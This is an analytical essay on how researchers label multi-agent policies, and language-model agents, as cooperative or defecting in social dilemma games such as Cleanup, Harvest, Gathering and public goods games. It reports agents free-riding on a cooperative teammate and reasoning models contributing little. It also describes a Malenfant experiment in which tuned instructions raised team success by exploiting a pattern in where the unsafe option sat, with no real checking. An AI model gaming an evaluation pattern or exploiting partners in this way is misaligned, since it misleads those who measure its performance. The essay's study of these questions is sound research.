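*OpenSocialJax* directly tests what happens when a language model's partners change. Guo and colleagues tested teams of five copies of one model and mixed teams of five different models, two closed (GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5) and three open (Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash), each playing one agent. The mixed teams had the same instructions, maps and hidden rules as the single-model teams, and the models changed places between episodes.

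In Cleanup, Claude's agent kept cleaning, and its share of the team's cleaning grew over the five trials, while DeepSeek's and Qwen's agents almost stopped cleaning. Claude's agent identified a teammate that never cleaned, but still selected clearing light waste as its best role. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. The models that cleaned least gained the most, and Claude's return fell far below what it earned among copies of itself.

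Guo and colleagues conclude that a single cooperative agent can sustain the river, though doing so leaves it worse off. The evidence that one agent did this alone is weaker than it seems. In the trial in which Claude's agent complained about one teammate, it also noted that the other three were lightening waste and that one of those three was clearing some too. If the shares count only tiles that an agent clears completely, as they do in the single-model teams, they leave out most of this help.

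Claude earned less in the mixed team than in an all-Claude team, but the all-Claude team had four other good cleaners. The difference therefore reflects both having worse cleaners as teammates and the effect of Claude's own cleaning. Separating the two would require knowing what Claude would have earned in the same mixed team if it had stopped cleaning, and it might have earned even less. In the separate test with GPT-6-Luna, a lone cooperator earned more than a defector in a team without cooperators. Claude's cleaning helped the free-riders, but it may also have been the best way for Claude to get apples.

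In Harvest, Claude's agent stopped leaving apples to help the patch regrow, though it still picked them when they were worth the most. The mixed team stripped its orchard about as quickly as teams of the other models did, and Claude's return fell to their level. In one episode, its agent wrote, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." In another, it noted that rivals stripped every patch by about step 50 to 65 of a 400-step trial, and wrote, "Apples held back mostly go to others."

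The rules of the two games help explain the difference. A player that cleans the river can eat some of the resulting apples even if nobody else helps, but a player that leaves an apple on the tree gets nothing from it if a rival eats it a moment later. An agent with the same motive in both games, whether concern for the group or for its own score, could therefore keep cleaning in one and stop holding back in the other. With only three episodes of each game, it's hard to say more about Claude's motives.

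### Was giving up a defection?

Claude's agent defected in the mixed orchard if judged by its conduct, because it ate apples that a restrained player would have left. Under Turner's test, it defected only if the switch raised its own return and lowered the group's total. Suppose one apple remains on the plus-shaped patch from the earlier example, and a rival will take it in ten steps. A patch with one apple grows 0.02 apples per step, so leaving it produces about 0.2 new apples before the rival takes it. A player that eats it at once gains an apple and lowers the group's total by about 0.2. That is still a defection under Turner's test, although the group loses very little.

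Calling it self-protection fits the motive better, because Claude was avoiding the sucker's payoff, which counts as fear rather than greed in the matrix game. But fear can also lead a player to defect too soon. A player that strips a patch because it wrongly expects its rivals to do so causes the same damage as a greedy one.

Whether giving up was sensible depends on whether the agent was right about the others. In the mixed teams the agent was right, since its rivals were already stripping the patches and one restrained player couldn't stop them. In one episode it had tried zapping the main offender without success. Giving up in those teams seems most fairly described as a sensible response to a situation the agent couldn't change.

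The same excuse is weaker for the all-Claude teams, which also held back less from the third trial on, because each agent's pessimism about the others was partly self-fulfilling. All five agents were copies of a model that could preserve a patch, and they might have kept the orchard alive if each had expected the others to hold back.

To help separate these explanations, Guo and colleagues could move Claude's agent from a mixed team to one with four players programmed to spare sparse patches. If the agent began to hold back again, its restraint would depend on its partners. If it kept stripping patches, greed would be a more likely explanation, though not the only one. The agent carries its notes from trial to trial, and a lesson such as "Eat fast" could keep it defecting in a team where restraint would serve it better. The experimenters would therefore have to run the test both with and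 without the old notes.

### Testing with a fixed range of partners

If a policy's label depends on its partners, an experimenter can choose the partners in advance and use the same ones for every policy. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces more than 80 such tests across 21 games, including versions of Harvest and Cleanup. Each test combines a game with a group of ready-made players, called bots. The policies being tested may train in the game without limit, but never with those bots.

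The tests come in three forms. In resident mode, the tested policies outnumber the bots, which shows whether their way of playing still works with a few unfamiliar partners. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority, and the tested policies have to fit in with them. In the universalization test, copies of a single policy fill every place, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved that way. A Cleanup player that only harvests may do very well as a visitor among cleaners, but five copies of it would have nothing to eat because none of them would clean.

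The designers can also choose bots that expose particular behaviour. One Cleanup bot cleans only if other players are cleaning. Free-riders can rely on unconditional cleaners indefinitely, but this bot does not clean for a group of free-riders.

Leibo and colleagues trained some players on their own rewards and others on rewards shared by the group, then tested them with strangers. In Stag Hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky, two of the learning methods did about equally well with either kind of reward when players met only their training partners. With strangers, the players trained on shared rewards did worse. They had learned only how to cooperate with other cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In Cleanup, however, only players trained on shared rewards did significantly better than random play.

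### What can a range of partners miss?

The main Melting Pot score is the average return of the tested players. It doesn't measure cooperation, because a tested player that free-rides on the bots' work can score well. Leibo and colleagues therefore also suggest measuring the bots' returns and how equal those returns are. On average, the bots earned more with players trained on shared rewards than with players trained on individual rewards.

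A later contest showed why the distinction matters. Twenty-three teams entered players in Melting Pot, and the organizers tested the finalists in 51 situations that the entrants hadn't seen. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results with a statistical model that estimates each entry's abilities from its scores and from the kinds of cooperation each situation required. The top entries were more likely to score well where the situation required no cooperative ability, and some lower-scoring entries seemed better at cooperating. The winner used hand-written rules tailored to particular games.

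This kind of analysis can separate cooperative skill from a high score, but someone must first decide which abilities each situation requires. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions need improvement, because some overlap and others apply to few situations.

The universalization test can penalize useful teamwork, which is the opposite of the main score's fault. Five full-time cleaners would leave all the apples uneaten, but a team of harvesters might need one of them. In a game about chemical reactions, Leibo and colleagues found players that did well together but badly when copies of one player filled every place. The players had learned to divide the work, which made them efficient as a team but dependent on one another.

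Averaging over partners also hides the pattern the test was meant to reveal. Across the five partners in the earlier table, the extortionate player cooperates in about 19% of rounds. If two more unconditional cooperators replaced tit-for-tat and the second extortionate player, the average would rise to 44% without any change in the policy. Reporting the rate for each partner is more informative.

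Choosing a large range of partners doesn't remove the problem. A public library contains about 230 policies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical in which someone adds a thousand more that nearly always cooperate, each defecting on a different move. An average over the enlarged library would mostly describe how a policy treats near-cooperators. Even if the range is varied, a policy could behave well with every partner in it and badly with one outside it.

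The Melting Pot bots also don't learn during a test, so a test with them can't show whether a policy leads its partners to cooperate more over time, as the extortionate player did in Press and Dyson's simulations. Adding partners that learn would help, but the label would then also depend on how long they had been learning.

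## How does the choice of labelled policies decide which dilemma a game is said to contain?

The conditions for a social dilemma compare four payoffs (R, P, S and T), which an experimenter gets by running particular policies. A game such as Gathering does not have these payoffs until someone has chosen which policy to label cooperative and which to label defecting. Depending on that choice, the same game can be classified as a Prisoner's Dilemma, another dilemma or no dilemma.

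### One game, three verdicts

In an example with invented numbers, two players each pick a level of aggression between 0 and 1 and keep to it for the whole game. Each then earns

3 + own aggression − 3 × other's aggression − 2 × own aggression × other's aggression

The last term is the loss from a fight, which happens only if both players are aggressive. The experimenter labels a player with aggression 0 the cooperator and then has to choose a defector.

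| Defector's aggression | R | P | S | T | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 2.375 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | −1 | Chicken |

More aggression raises a player's own payoff only while the other player's aggression is below 0.5. Attacking a peaceful player therefore always raises the attacker's payoff, so both rows show greed. Fighting back raises a player's payoff against the mild defector but not against the harsh one, so only the first row shows fear.

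The choice of cooperative policy also affects which dilemma is reported. If the experimenter labels a policy with aggression 0.6 cooperative and one with aggression 1 defecting, then R = 1.08, P = −1, S = −0.6 and T = 1. These payoffs show neither greed nor fear, so the experimenter would report no dilemma, even though two peaceful players in this game would each have a reason to attack.

The rules still limit which dilemmas the game can be said to contain. No pair of policies here gives a Stag Hunt, because fear requires a defector below 0.5, and a cooperator gentler than that always gives its partner an incentive to attack.

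In some games the labels hardly matter. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) points out that experimenters can build a dilemma into the traditional public goods game. They set the fund's multiplier above 1 but below the number of players. Each dollar then returns less than a dollar to the giver and more than a dollar to the group, whatever the others give, so any two levels of contribution produce a Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper adds that this is hard to do with the rules of a game that unfolds over time and space. Researchers studying such games have to run policies and look at the payoffs.

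### The matrices from Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues took their cooperative policies from mild training conditions and their defecting policies from harsh ones. To fill a matrix, they drew two pairs of policies, each with one cooperator and one defector, and played the policies in one pair against those in the other for an episode. They entered the rewards in the cells and repeated this with new draws until the average rewards settled. They used this procedure for every combination of apple regrowth and time-out length they tested in Gathering, and also for Wolfpack.

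Some of the matrices weren't dilemmas, either because mutual cooperation didn't beat mutual defection or because there was neither greed nor fear. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove a rival and take all the apples. Fear arose because a peaceful player facing an aggressor gets no apples, while two aggressive players tend to take turns removing each other, which gives each some time alone to collect them. Wolfpack produced all three classic types: Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt.

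These results show how the type of dilemma varies with the settings of the game, but not how it would vary with the choice of policies, because each game's two policy sets came from the extremes of the training conditions. Repeating the analysis with milder defectors would test the effect of that choice, and it would take little extra work because those policies were already trained to measure beam use across the whole range.

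### What an average hides

Suppose the defecting set in the aggression game contains equal numbers of mild defectors (0.25) and harsh ones (1). The average payoffs are R = 3, P = 0.97, S = 1.13 and T = 3.63, which is Chicken. Yet a peaceful player that meets a mild defector is in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The averaged matrix changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to Chicken when harsh defectors make up more than a third of the set, and the definition doesn't specify what proportions to use.

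Yasir and colleagues applied the same sampling method to a small Stag Hunt game and published the resulting matrices. Two players move around a 5×5 grid with a stag and two plants. Each player receives 25 for a joint hunt and 2 for foraging, and a player that reaches the stag alone loses 1. The table gives the row player's average payoffs over 5,000 episodes in three versions of the game, all with a stag that moves at random.

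| Starting positions | R | P | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players and stag fixed | 15.29 | 1.98 | 0.49 | 2.02 |
| Players random, stag fixed | 10.76 | 1.93 | 0.45 | 1.95 |
| Players and stag random | 8.38 | 1.95 | 0.42 | 1.96 |

All three are Stag Hunts, with fear but no greed. But two players that always hunted together would earn 25 each, so the policies labelled cooperative often failed to hunt together. If all the remaining episodes ended in foraging, they hunted together in about 58%, 38% and 28% of episodes. We can't tell from the averages whether every pair of cooperators sometimes succeeded, or a few pairs always did and the rest never did. A pair that never hunted together would earn no more than two foragers would, and so wouldn't face a dilemma.

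The S column has a similar problem. A player that always hunted the stag would lose 1 point with a foraging partner, but the cooperators averaged between 0.4 and 0.5, probably because they foraged about half the time themselves. The fear in the matrix is therefore about 1.5 points, while a player that always hunted would face about 3.

### Some labelled pairs, or all of them?

Leibo and colleagues require the conditions to hold from at least some starting states. They don't say whether the conditions must hold for one pair of labelled policies, for every pair, or on average.

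Requiring every pair to pass would be too strict if thresholds on beam use define the sets. A Gathering player that never moves fires no shots, so it counts as cooperative. Two such players collect nothing, while two aggressive ones collect at least some apples, so mutual cooperation does worse than mutual defection and Gathering fails the test. Requiring only one pair to pass seems too lenient, because an experimenter who tried enough pairs might find one that passed by chance in training. In practice, researchers use the average over pairs, which depends on the mix of policies they sampled.

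It would be more informative to report how many pairs of cooperating and defecting policies meet the conditions for a dilemma, and which type each pair gives. In the aggression game, suppose every cooperator has an aggression level of at most 0.1 and every defector has a level of at least 0.2. Every pair gives a dilemma, but it is a Prisoner's Dilemma if the defector's level is below 0.5 and Chicken if it is above. It is therefore safer to claim that this game contains a dilemma than to claim which one it contains.

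Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma as the game together with its two policy sets, but then also use the term for the game alone. Du and colleagues restate the definition and use the term only for the game and the sets together, which is more accurate.

### Which policies belong in the matrix?

Empirical game-theoretic analysis replaces a long game with a small table of chosen policies, and researchers have used it well beyond social dilemmas. A survey of the method, *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), says that all analysis is relative to the strategies included, and that adding more strategies brings the table closer to the full game. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) suggests judging a selection by whether it covers the solutions of the full game, at least approximately.

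This gives a reason to think Chicken describes the full aggression game better than the Prisoner's Dilemma does. If players can choose only aggression levels 0 and 0.25, both choose 0.25 in equilibrium. But in the full game, a player facing 0.25 can raise its payoff from 2.375 to 2.75 by choosing 1. If players can choose only 0 and 1, there are equilibria in which one is peaceful and the other fully aggressive. These remain equilibria in the full game, because neither player could do better at any level in between.

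Applying the same check to Gathering would mean training a new player against each fixed policy to see whether it finds a better reply. This training would take a lot of computation and might miss the best reply.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* tests for a dilemma with the price of anarchy, which doesn't require labelled policies. This is the largest possible total payoff divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. In the aggression game, the largest total is 6. At the worst equilibrium, both players choose 0.5 and the total is 3, so the ratio is 2 and the game is a dilemma. But the ratio doesn't distinguish greed from fear, and in a game like Harvest nobody can list all the equilibria.

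### Two definitions for larger groups

For groups of any size, Hughes and colleagues require mutual cooperation to beat both mutual defection and being exploited. Defecting must also pay when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* has a different list:

1. Whatever the others do, the group's total is higher if a player cooperates than if it defects.
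2. For each player, there is at least one combination of the others' policies against which defecting pays.
3. Every player prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

With two players, the condition on the group's total becomes 2R > T + S and T + S > 2P. Hughes and colleagues leave out the first inequality. The second is new, and means that even a lone cooperator must help its partner by more than it loses. Any two-player game that meets all three conditions also meets the four that Leibo and colleagues use, but the reverse isn't true.

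| Game | R, P, S, T | Leibo and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 1, 0, 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same with more temptation | 3, 1, 0, 8 | No | Yes | No |
| Stag Hunt on a grid, random starts | 8.38, 1.95, 0.42, 1.96 | Yes | Yes | No |

The grid Stag Hunt fails the last test because a player that switches from foraging to hunting alone lowers the pair's total from 3.9 to about 2.4. Games that need several contributors at once have the same problem. Guo and colleagues check the games in *SocialJax*, including Cleanup, against the conditions from Hughes and colleagues. If a lone cleaner in Cleanup can't lower the pollution enough for apples to grow, it adds nothing to the total, and the game fails the stricter test.

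The stricter test is looser in one respect, because it would accept a game where defecting gives a higher payoff only if exactly two of the other four players cooperate. That is neither fear nor greed in the sense that Hughes and colleagues use. Hughes and colleagues also average over all the cooperators and all the defectors, so one player could prefer mutual defection without changing whether the game counts as a social dilemma. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level* requires every player to prefer mutual cooperation, as Demir and colleagues do in their version for unequal players.

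### Comparing a player with its teammates

Hughes and colleagues write both fear and greed as R_d(i) > R_c(i), where i is the number of cooperators in the group. Read literally, this compares a defector with a cooperator in the same group, but fear and greed depend on what one player would earn from each choice. In an invented example, a lone cleaner earns 10 and its four teammates earn 15 each, but all five earn nothing if nobody cleans. The cleaner earns less than its teammates, so the inequality holds and the game appears to contain fear. Yet the cleaner has no reason to stop, because it would then earn nothing. Guo and colleagues avoid this mistake in *OpenSocialJax* by counting cooperators only among the other players.

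*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) reports that people who contributed more than their group's average in Clean Up ate fewer apples than their peers. This shows that contributors fell behind, but not that they would have eaten more by contributing less. The study also sorted people into cooperators and defectors and drew a Schelling diagram, which met the conditions from Hughes and colleagues. The diagram is better evidence, but people who choose to clean may also differ from the others in skill.

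Studies of similar games can also reach different conclusions about which dilemma they contain. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes diagrams for Cleanup and Harvest in which even exploited cooperators earn more than players do when everyone defects. If this holds for a lone cooperator, neither game has fear. Guo and colleagues found fear in their version of Harvest, where they defined cooperation and defection through instructions to a language model. The two versions of Harvest differ in both their rules and their labelled policies, so we can't tell which explains the different results.

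### A proof that depends on its defectors

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, prove that their game is a sequential social dilemma instead of estimating its payoffs. In the game, language-model agents harvest from a shared stock in repeated cycles. After each harvest, what remains multiplies by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a maximum. The proof relies on a sustainability threshold, the most that each agent can take if the stock is to return to its maximum:

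threshold = (factor × current stock − maximum) ÷ (number of agents × factor)

With eight agents, a full stock of 100 and a growth factor of 2, the threshold is 6.25 per agent. At that threshold, the group takes 50, and the remaining 50 doubles to 100.

In the proof, cooperative policies harvest at the threshold and defecting policies harvest more than that on average. The other agents count as a single opponent, so there are four payoffs. If everyone cooperates, the stock lasts forever and each agent gets R, the largest payoff. According to the proof, the stock eventually runs out in every other case. Mutual defectors then each get a limited amount (P), a lone defector gets slightly more (T), and a lone cooperator gets slightly less (S). So R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S and P > S. Since T < R, the proof establishes fear but not greed, and the game it describes is a Stag Hunt.

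Most of this assumes that any defection destroys the stock, but whether it does depends on how the cooperators respond. Suppose the growth factor is always 2, seven cooperators keep taking 6.25 and one defector takes 7.25. The stock falls from 100 to 98, 94, 86, 70 and then 38, which is too little for another full harvest. But the threshold depends on the current stock, so cooperators who follow it would cut back. If they take 6 each when the stock is 98 and the defector takes 7, the remaining 49 units grow back to 98, and this can continue forever.

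The long-run payoffs per cycle, with defectors that always take one unit above the threshold, are as follows.

| Agent | Harvest per cycle |
|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates (R) | 6.25 |
| Lone defector (T) | 7 |
| Lone cooperator (S) | 4.5 |
| Everyone defects (P) | 5.25 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with both greed and fear, and the stock survives even if everyone defects. These mild defectors meet the proof's definition of defection but don't have the payoffs the proof assigns them.

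The paper's experiments also suggest that a group can survive some overharvesting. In one set of ten runs with 20 agents, competitive leaders averaged about 6.5 units per cycle, while the threshold at full stock would be 2.5 with a factor of 2. The stock still lasted all six cycles in every run. Six cycles are too few to rule out an eventual collapse, but other leaders took only about 1.5 to 2.2 units, which left room for the competitive ones to take more. An agent that regularly takes less than the threshold has no label in the proof, because cooperators harvest at the threshold and defectors above it.

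The proof also assumes that a lone defector gains very little. In a six-cycle game with eight agents, seven cooperators would take 43.75 units in the first cycle. A defector that took the remaining 56.25 would end the game at once, but would still earn more than the 37.5 units it would get by cooperating for all six cycles. The game is probably a social dilemma for many choices of defecting policy, including this one, but to prove that it is a Stag Hunt, Faulkner and colleagues would have to specify how much defectors take and whether cooperators cut back as the stock shrinks.

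## How do the labels shape what is later said about agents?

The labels affect claims about agents as well as games. A researcher counts beam shots or contributions and calls the result cooperation or defection, and others then use the word to describe the agent's character. That description can be wrong even when the count is accurate, because an agent can fire, harvest or clean more for reasons unrelated to its attitude towards others.

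### Bigger networks, more shots

Leibo and colleagues found that larger neural networks attacked more in Gathering, however scarce the apples were, but hunted alone less in Wolfpack. Neither "bigger networks defect more" nor "bigger networks cooperate more" is therefore true of both games. A claim that fits both is that larger networks were better at learning whichever behaviour was harder, which was attacking in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack. The researchers inferred this explanation from the results and didn't test it separately. One test would be to give players in Gathering a beam that aims itself. If aiming is the obstacle, smaller networks should then attack about as often as larger ones.

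Players with a higher discount factor, who give more weight to later rewards, defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because the attacker benefits only after the rival is gone. For illustration, suppose that attacking loses a player one apple now and brings three extra apples 40 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, those three apples are worth 3 × 0.99⁴⁰, or about 2.0, which is more than the one apple lost, so the attack is worthwhile. With a factor of 0.9, they are worth only about 0.04, so it isn't. Both players are maximizing only their own apples, and neither is more hostile than the other.

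In Wolfpack, far-sighted wolves hunted alone more often. We might expect the opposite, since a wolf that waits for its partner gives up a reward now for a larger one later. "Far-sighted agents defect more" describes the results in both games, but Leibo and colleagues explain it only for the other game.

### From a rate to a headline

Leibo and colleagues were themselves the first to apply the label to the tag count, in a post for their company, DeepMind. They wrote that agents capable of more complex strategies tagged their rival more often in Gathering, "i.e. behave less cooperatively". Their paper also describes policies as "highly aggressive", but these were policies trained where apples were scarce or tagged players stayed out for a long time.

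Journalists went further. Quartz, in *Google’s AI got “highly aggressive” when competition got stressful*, applied "highly aggressive" to Google's AI in general and wrote that the behaviour raised questions about the link between intelligence and aggression. Kahn (2017), in Bloomberg's *Google just found the one question it can’t yet answer*, introduced the result for larger networks with "Rather chillingly". Morris (2017), in Fortune's *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*, concluded that smart robots have "no inherent hesitation to harm one another", and presumably none about harming a human in their way.

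All three articles also reported that the more capable agents cooperated more in Wolfpack, and two included the explanation about difficulty. The Wolfpack result is evidence against a general link between intelligence and aggression, but it appeared after the alarming part of each article. The table lists what each claim assumes.

| Claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Larger networks fired more in Gathering | Only that the count is right |
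| Larger networks cooperated less in Gathering | Firing is a good measure of defection in this game |
| Larger networks cooperate less | Other games give the same result, which Wolfpack didn't |
| More intelligent AI is more aggressive | Network size measures intelligence, and tagging resembles aggression outside the game |
| Robots won't hesitate to harm people | Robots will learn from rewards as simple as those in Gathering |

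The last claim also misinterprets the agents' lack of hesitation. They earned points for apples and lost none for tagging, so they had no reason to learn to hesitate. Morris acknowledges that designers could give robots rules that override their other goals. Leibo told Kahn that the agents had no short-term memory and couldn't infer each other's intentions. Such agents can't hold a grudge or remember who fired first, so they lack much of what people usually mean by an aggressive character.

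Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, wrote that the agents' shooting tells us "nothing at all", under the subtitle "If you don't want AI agents to shoot, don't give them guns." That is a fair reply to the headlines but too dismissive of the experiments, which revealed a difference between the two games that is not visible in the payoffs.

### Unwilling or unable?

A measure of cooperation can also change because an agent becomes more skilled. An agent that has just learned how to help can seem to be growing more public-spirited, just as untrained players in Harvest can look restrained.

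Qwen3.5-4B, the weakest language model in *OpenSocialJax*, shows how easily this could happen. It was the only one of the eight models whose effective number of cleaners rose over the five trials. Its teams cleared their first waste tile at around step 324 of 400 in the first trial, and at around step 63 in later trials. Its agents needed about 21 pick-ups to obtain each working tool, when two are usually enough, and more than half of the tools they made replaced one they had just lost. Guo and colleagues attribute the rise to the agents mastering the tools late, not to growing cooperation.

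Skill can also affect an agent's willingness to help, because a less skilled agent gives up more to do the same amount of good. Qwen3.5-4B spent about 10 steps making tools for every tile it cleared or lightened, followed by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 3.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.6. Two agents that cared equally about the group might therefore make different choices about cleaning. DeepSeek's agents almost stopped cleaning in the mixed teams, perhaps partly because cleaning took them longer than it took Claude's agent. Giving every agent a working tool at the start would remove most of this difference and make the rest easier to interpret.

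Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, designed a game that separates understanding from willingness. Each agent has a list of options with visible values, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only a partner can discover which, by paying a fee and giving up a reward of 0.35 that it could earn from its own work. It can then post a warning. In the controlled version of the game, scripted partners guarantee that the team succeeds if the tested agent pays and fails if it doesn't. Success is worth 1 point in total, so paying is in the agent's own interest only if

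its share of the team's reward > 0.35 + the fee

With a fee of 0.10, the agent breaks even at a share of 45%. If its share is 40%, it loses 0.05 points by helping, although the pair as a whole gains.

Malenfant asked five leading models which choice would earn them more, and each answered correctly at least 99.7% of the time. But when helping would lower its own payoff, Fable 5 still helped in 97.9% of decisions and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below the break-even point. In their stated reasons, the models that helped sometimes acknowledged the loss but put more weight on keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. Malenfant concludes that understanding the payoffs, pursuing the assigned objective and being willing to cooperate are three separate properties. A single helping rate can't distinguish them, so Fable 5's high rate could count as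 generosity or as a failure to pursue its assigned goal.

A high success rate doesn't prove that agents helped each other either. Malenfant used an automatic method to improve the instructions given to another model, Muse Spark 1.1, in the full game. Its teams' success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of agents that paid to check their partner's options fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In this version, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, so agents could avoid it without a warning. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern, and to zero when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one.

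### Do reasoning models free-ride?

Researchers now apply the same labels to language models, sometimes in the titles of their papers. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, report that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, "become free-riders" in a public goods game. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round:

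1. Every agent chooses one of two groups. Members of one can reward and punish each other, and members of the other can't.
2. Every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its group's fund. The fund multiplies contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the group's members.
3. Members of the first group can spend further tokens on one another. Each token spent adds one to the target's payoff as a reward or takes away three as a punishment.

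If all seven agents join the same group, each contributed token returns about 0.23 tokens to the giver and 1.6 to the group. An agent counts as a free-rider if it contributes 5 tokens or fewer, and as a high contributor if it contributes 15 or more. The table gives the results, with the reasoning models in the last five rows. The three o3-mini rows show the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

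| Model | Average contribution | 5 tokens or fewer | 15 tokens or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 53% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 24% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 44% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 11% |
| o3-mini, high (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 66% |

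The label "free-riders" fits only some of the reasoning models, although they contributed less on average. At medium effort, o3-mini never contributed 5 tokens or fewer, and at low effort it rarely did. At both effort levels it kept giving roughly half of its tokens whatever happened, so most of its decisions fell between the two thresholds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues classify this as rigid behaviour and distinguish it from o1-mini's decline towards contributing nothing.

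The o3-mini rows are also the closest to a controlled test of reasoning, because the other comparisons are between models that differ in many ways. As o3-mini reasoned more, its average contribution rose, but its rate of free-riding fell from 7% to 0% and then rose to 30%. Whether more reasoning made it less cooperative therefore depends on the measure, and the high-effort result comes from a single run, which is too little to settle the question.

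The percentages are shares of decisions: for o1-mini, 69.33% is 364 of the 525 decisions that seven agents make over five runs of 15 rounds each. The same figure could come from a few agents that never contribute or from many that stop partway through. Since o1-mini's contributions declined over time, "became a free-rider" is probably a better description than "is a free-rider".

The most generous model may have been acting out of self-interest. In a published example, a Llama agent contributes all 20 tokens to maximize the fund's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". It also hopes others will reward it, but unless they do, contributing lowers its payoff in any group of two or more. An o1-mini agent gives the same motive for contributing nothing, and its arithmetic is correct. If the Llama agent's explanation is accurate, the two agents differ more in how well they understand the game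 than in how much they care about the group. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that cooperative agents appealed to the common good far more often than defecting ones, but warn against treating any of this behaviour as evidence of intent or moral reasoning.

When the researchers varied the rules and the wording for Llama and o1-mini, the contrast between the two largely remained. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games of cooperation and punishment, and found that the reasoning models consistently cooperated less. The difference between the two groups is less clear among newer models.

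### Defecting on instruction

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four one-shot dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players gain by undercutting each other's price. Every recent model almost always defected, with or without reasoning, including Gemini 3 Flash, which was tested in both modes. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model in the test, often cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers may now train even non-reasoning models on text from reasoning models.

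But the experimenters had told every model to maximize its own points, which in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting. These results therefore measure how well a model follows a selfish instruction, and they give little evidence of what it would do without one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their models no goal, so their game is a better test of default behaviour. It is also hard to attribute GPT-4o's cooperation to goodwill, because in some cases it recognized which action was best for it and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

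Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games but kept the selfish instruction. The table shows the average payoff across all four games, scaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

| Version of the games | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Played once, unchanged | 0.07 |
| New partner each round, whose past actions the player sees | 0.32 |
| The same, with the records of that partner's past partners | 0.23 |
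| Same partner for many rounds | 0.59 |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 0.70 |
| Contracts with payments that depend on actions | 0.80 |

Contracts show most clearly why a selfish player might cooperate. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, R = 2, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 3. Suppose both players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2 points, leaving the defector with 1 and the cooperator with 2. A player now earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does. A player that defected to maximize its own payoff would therefore cooperate under the contract for the same reason. The models' stated reasons fit this account. Under each change to the games, they most often cited maximizing their own payoff and playing the best strategy.

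*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, compared several language models with people and found that some of the models cooperated persistently more than the people did. Falcon, Gemma and Qwen cooperated at high rates whether they kept the same partner or changed partners, while Llama and Phi cooperated more when partners changed. These models had instructions to behave like human decision-makers. "Language models defect" and "language models cooperate too much" can therefore both accurately summarize experiments on the same kind of game that used different models and instructions.

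### Does cooperation in one game predict it in another?

The main argument for such labels is that they help people compare agents and predict what they will do. Researchers cannot test an agent in every situation, so when it shares in one game, they want to know whether it will share in the next.

There is good evidence that how cooperative people are in one setting predicts, to some extent, how cooperative they are in others. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* studied more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, and found that their cooperation was stable across settings and over time. *Cooperative phenotype predicts climate change belief and pro-environmental behaviour* looked beyond the laboratory, and linked 897 New Zealanders' cooperation in economic games to how they said in a survey that they treated the environment.

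*Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology* found that two general preferences, one for cooperation and one for punishment, could account for people's behaviour across a large set of games. If agents are similar, counting attacks and fines separately will predict their behaviour better than a single count of beam shots that combines them.

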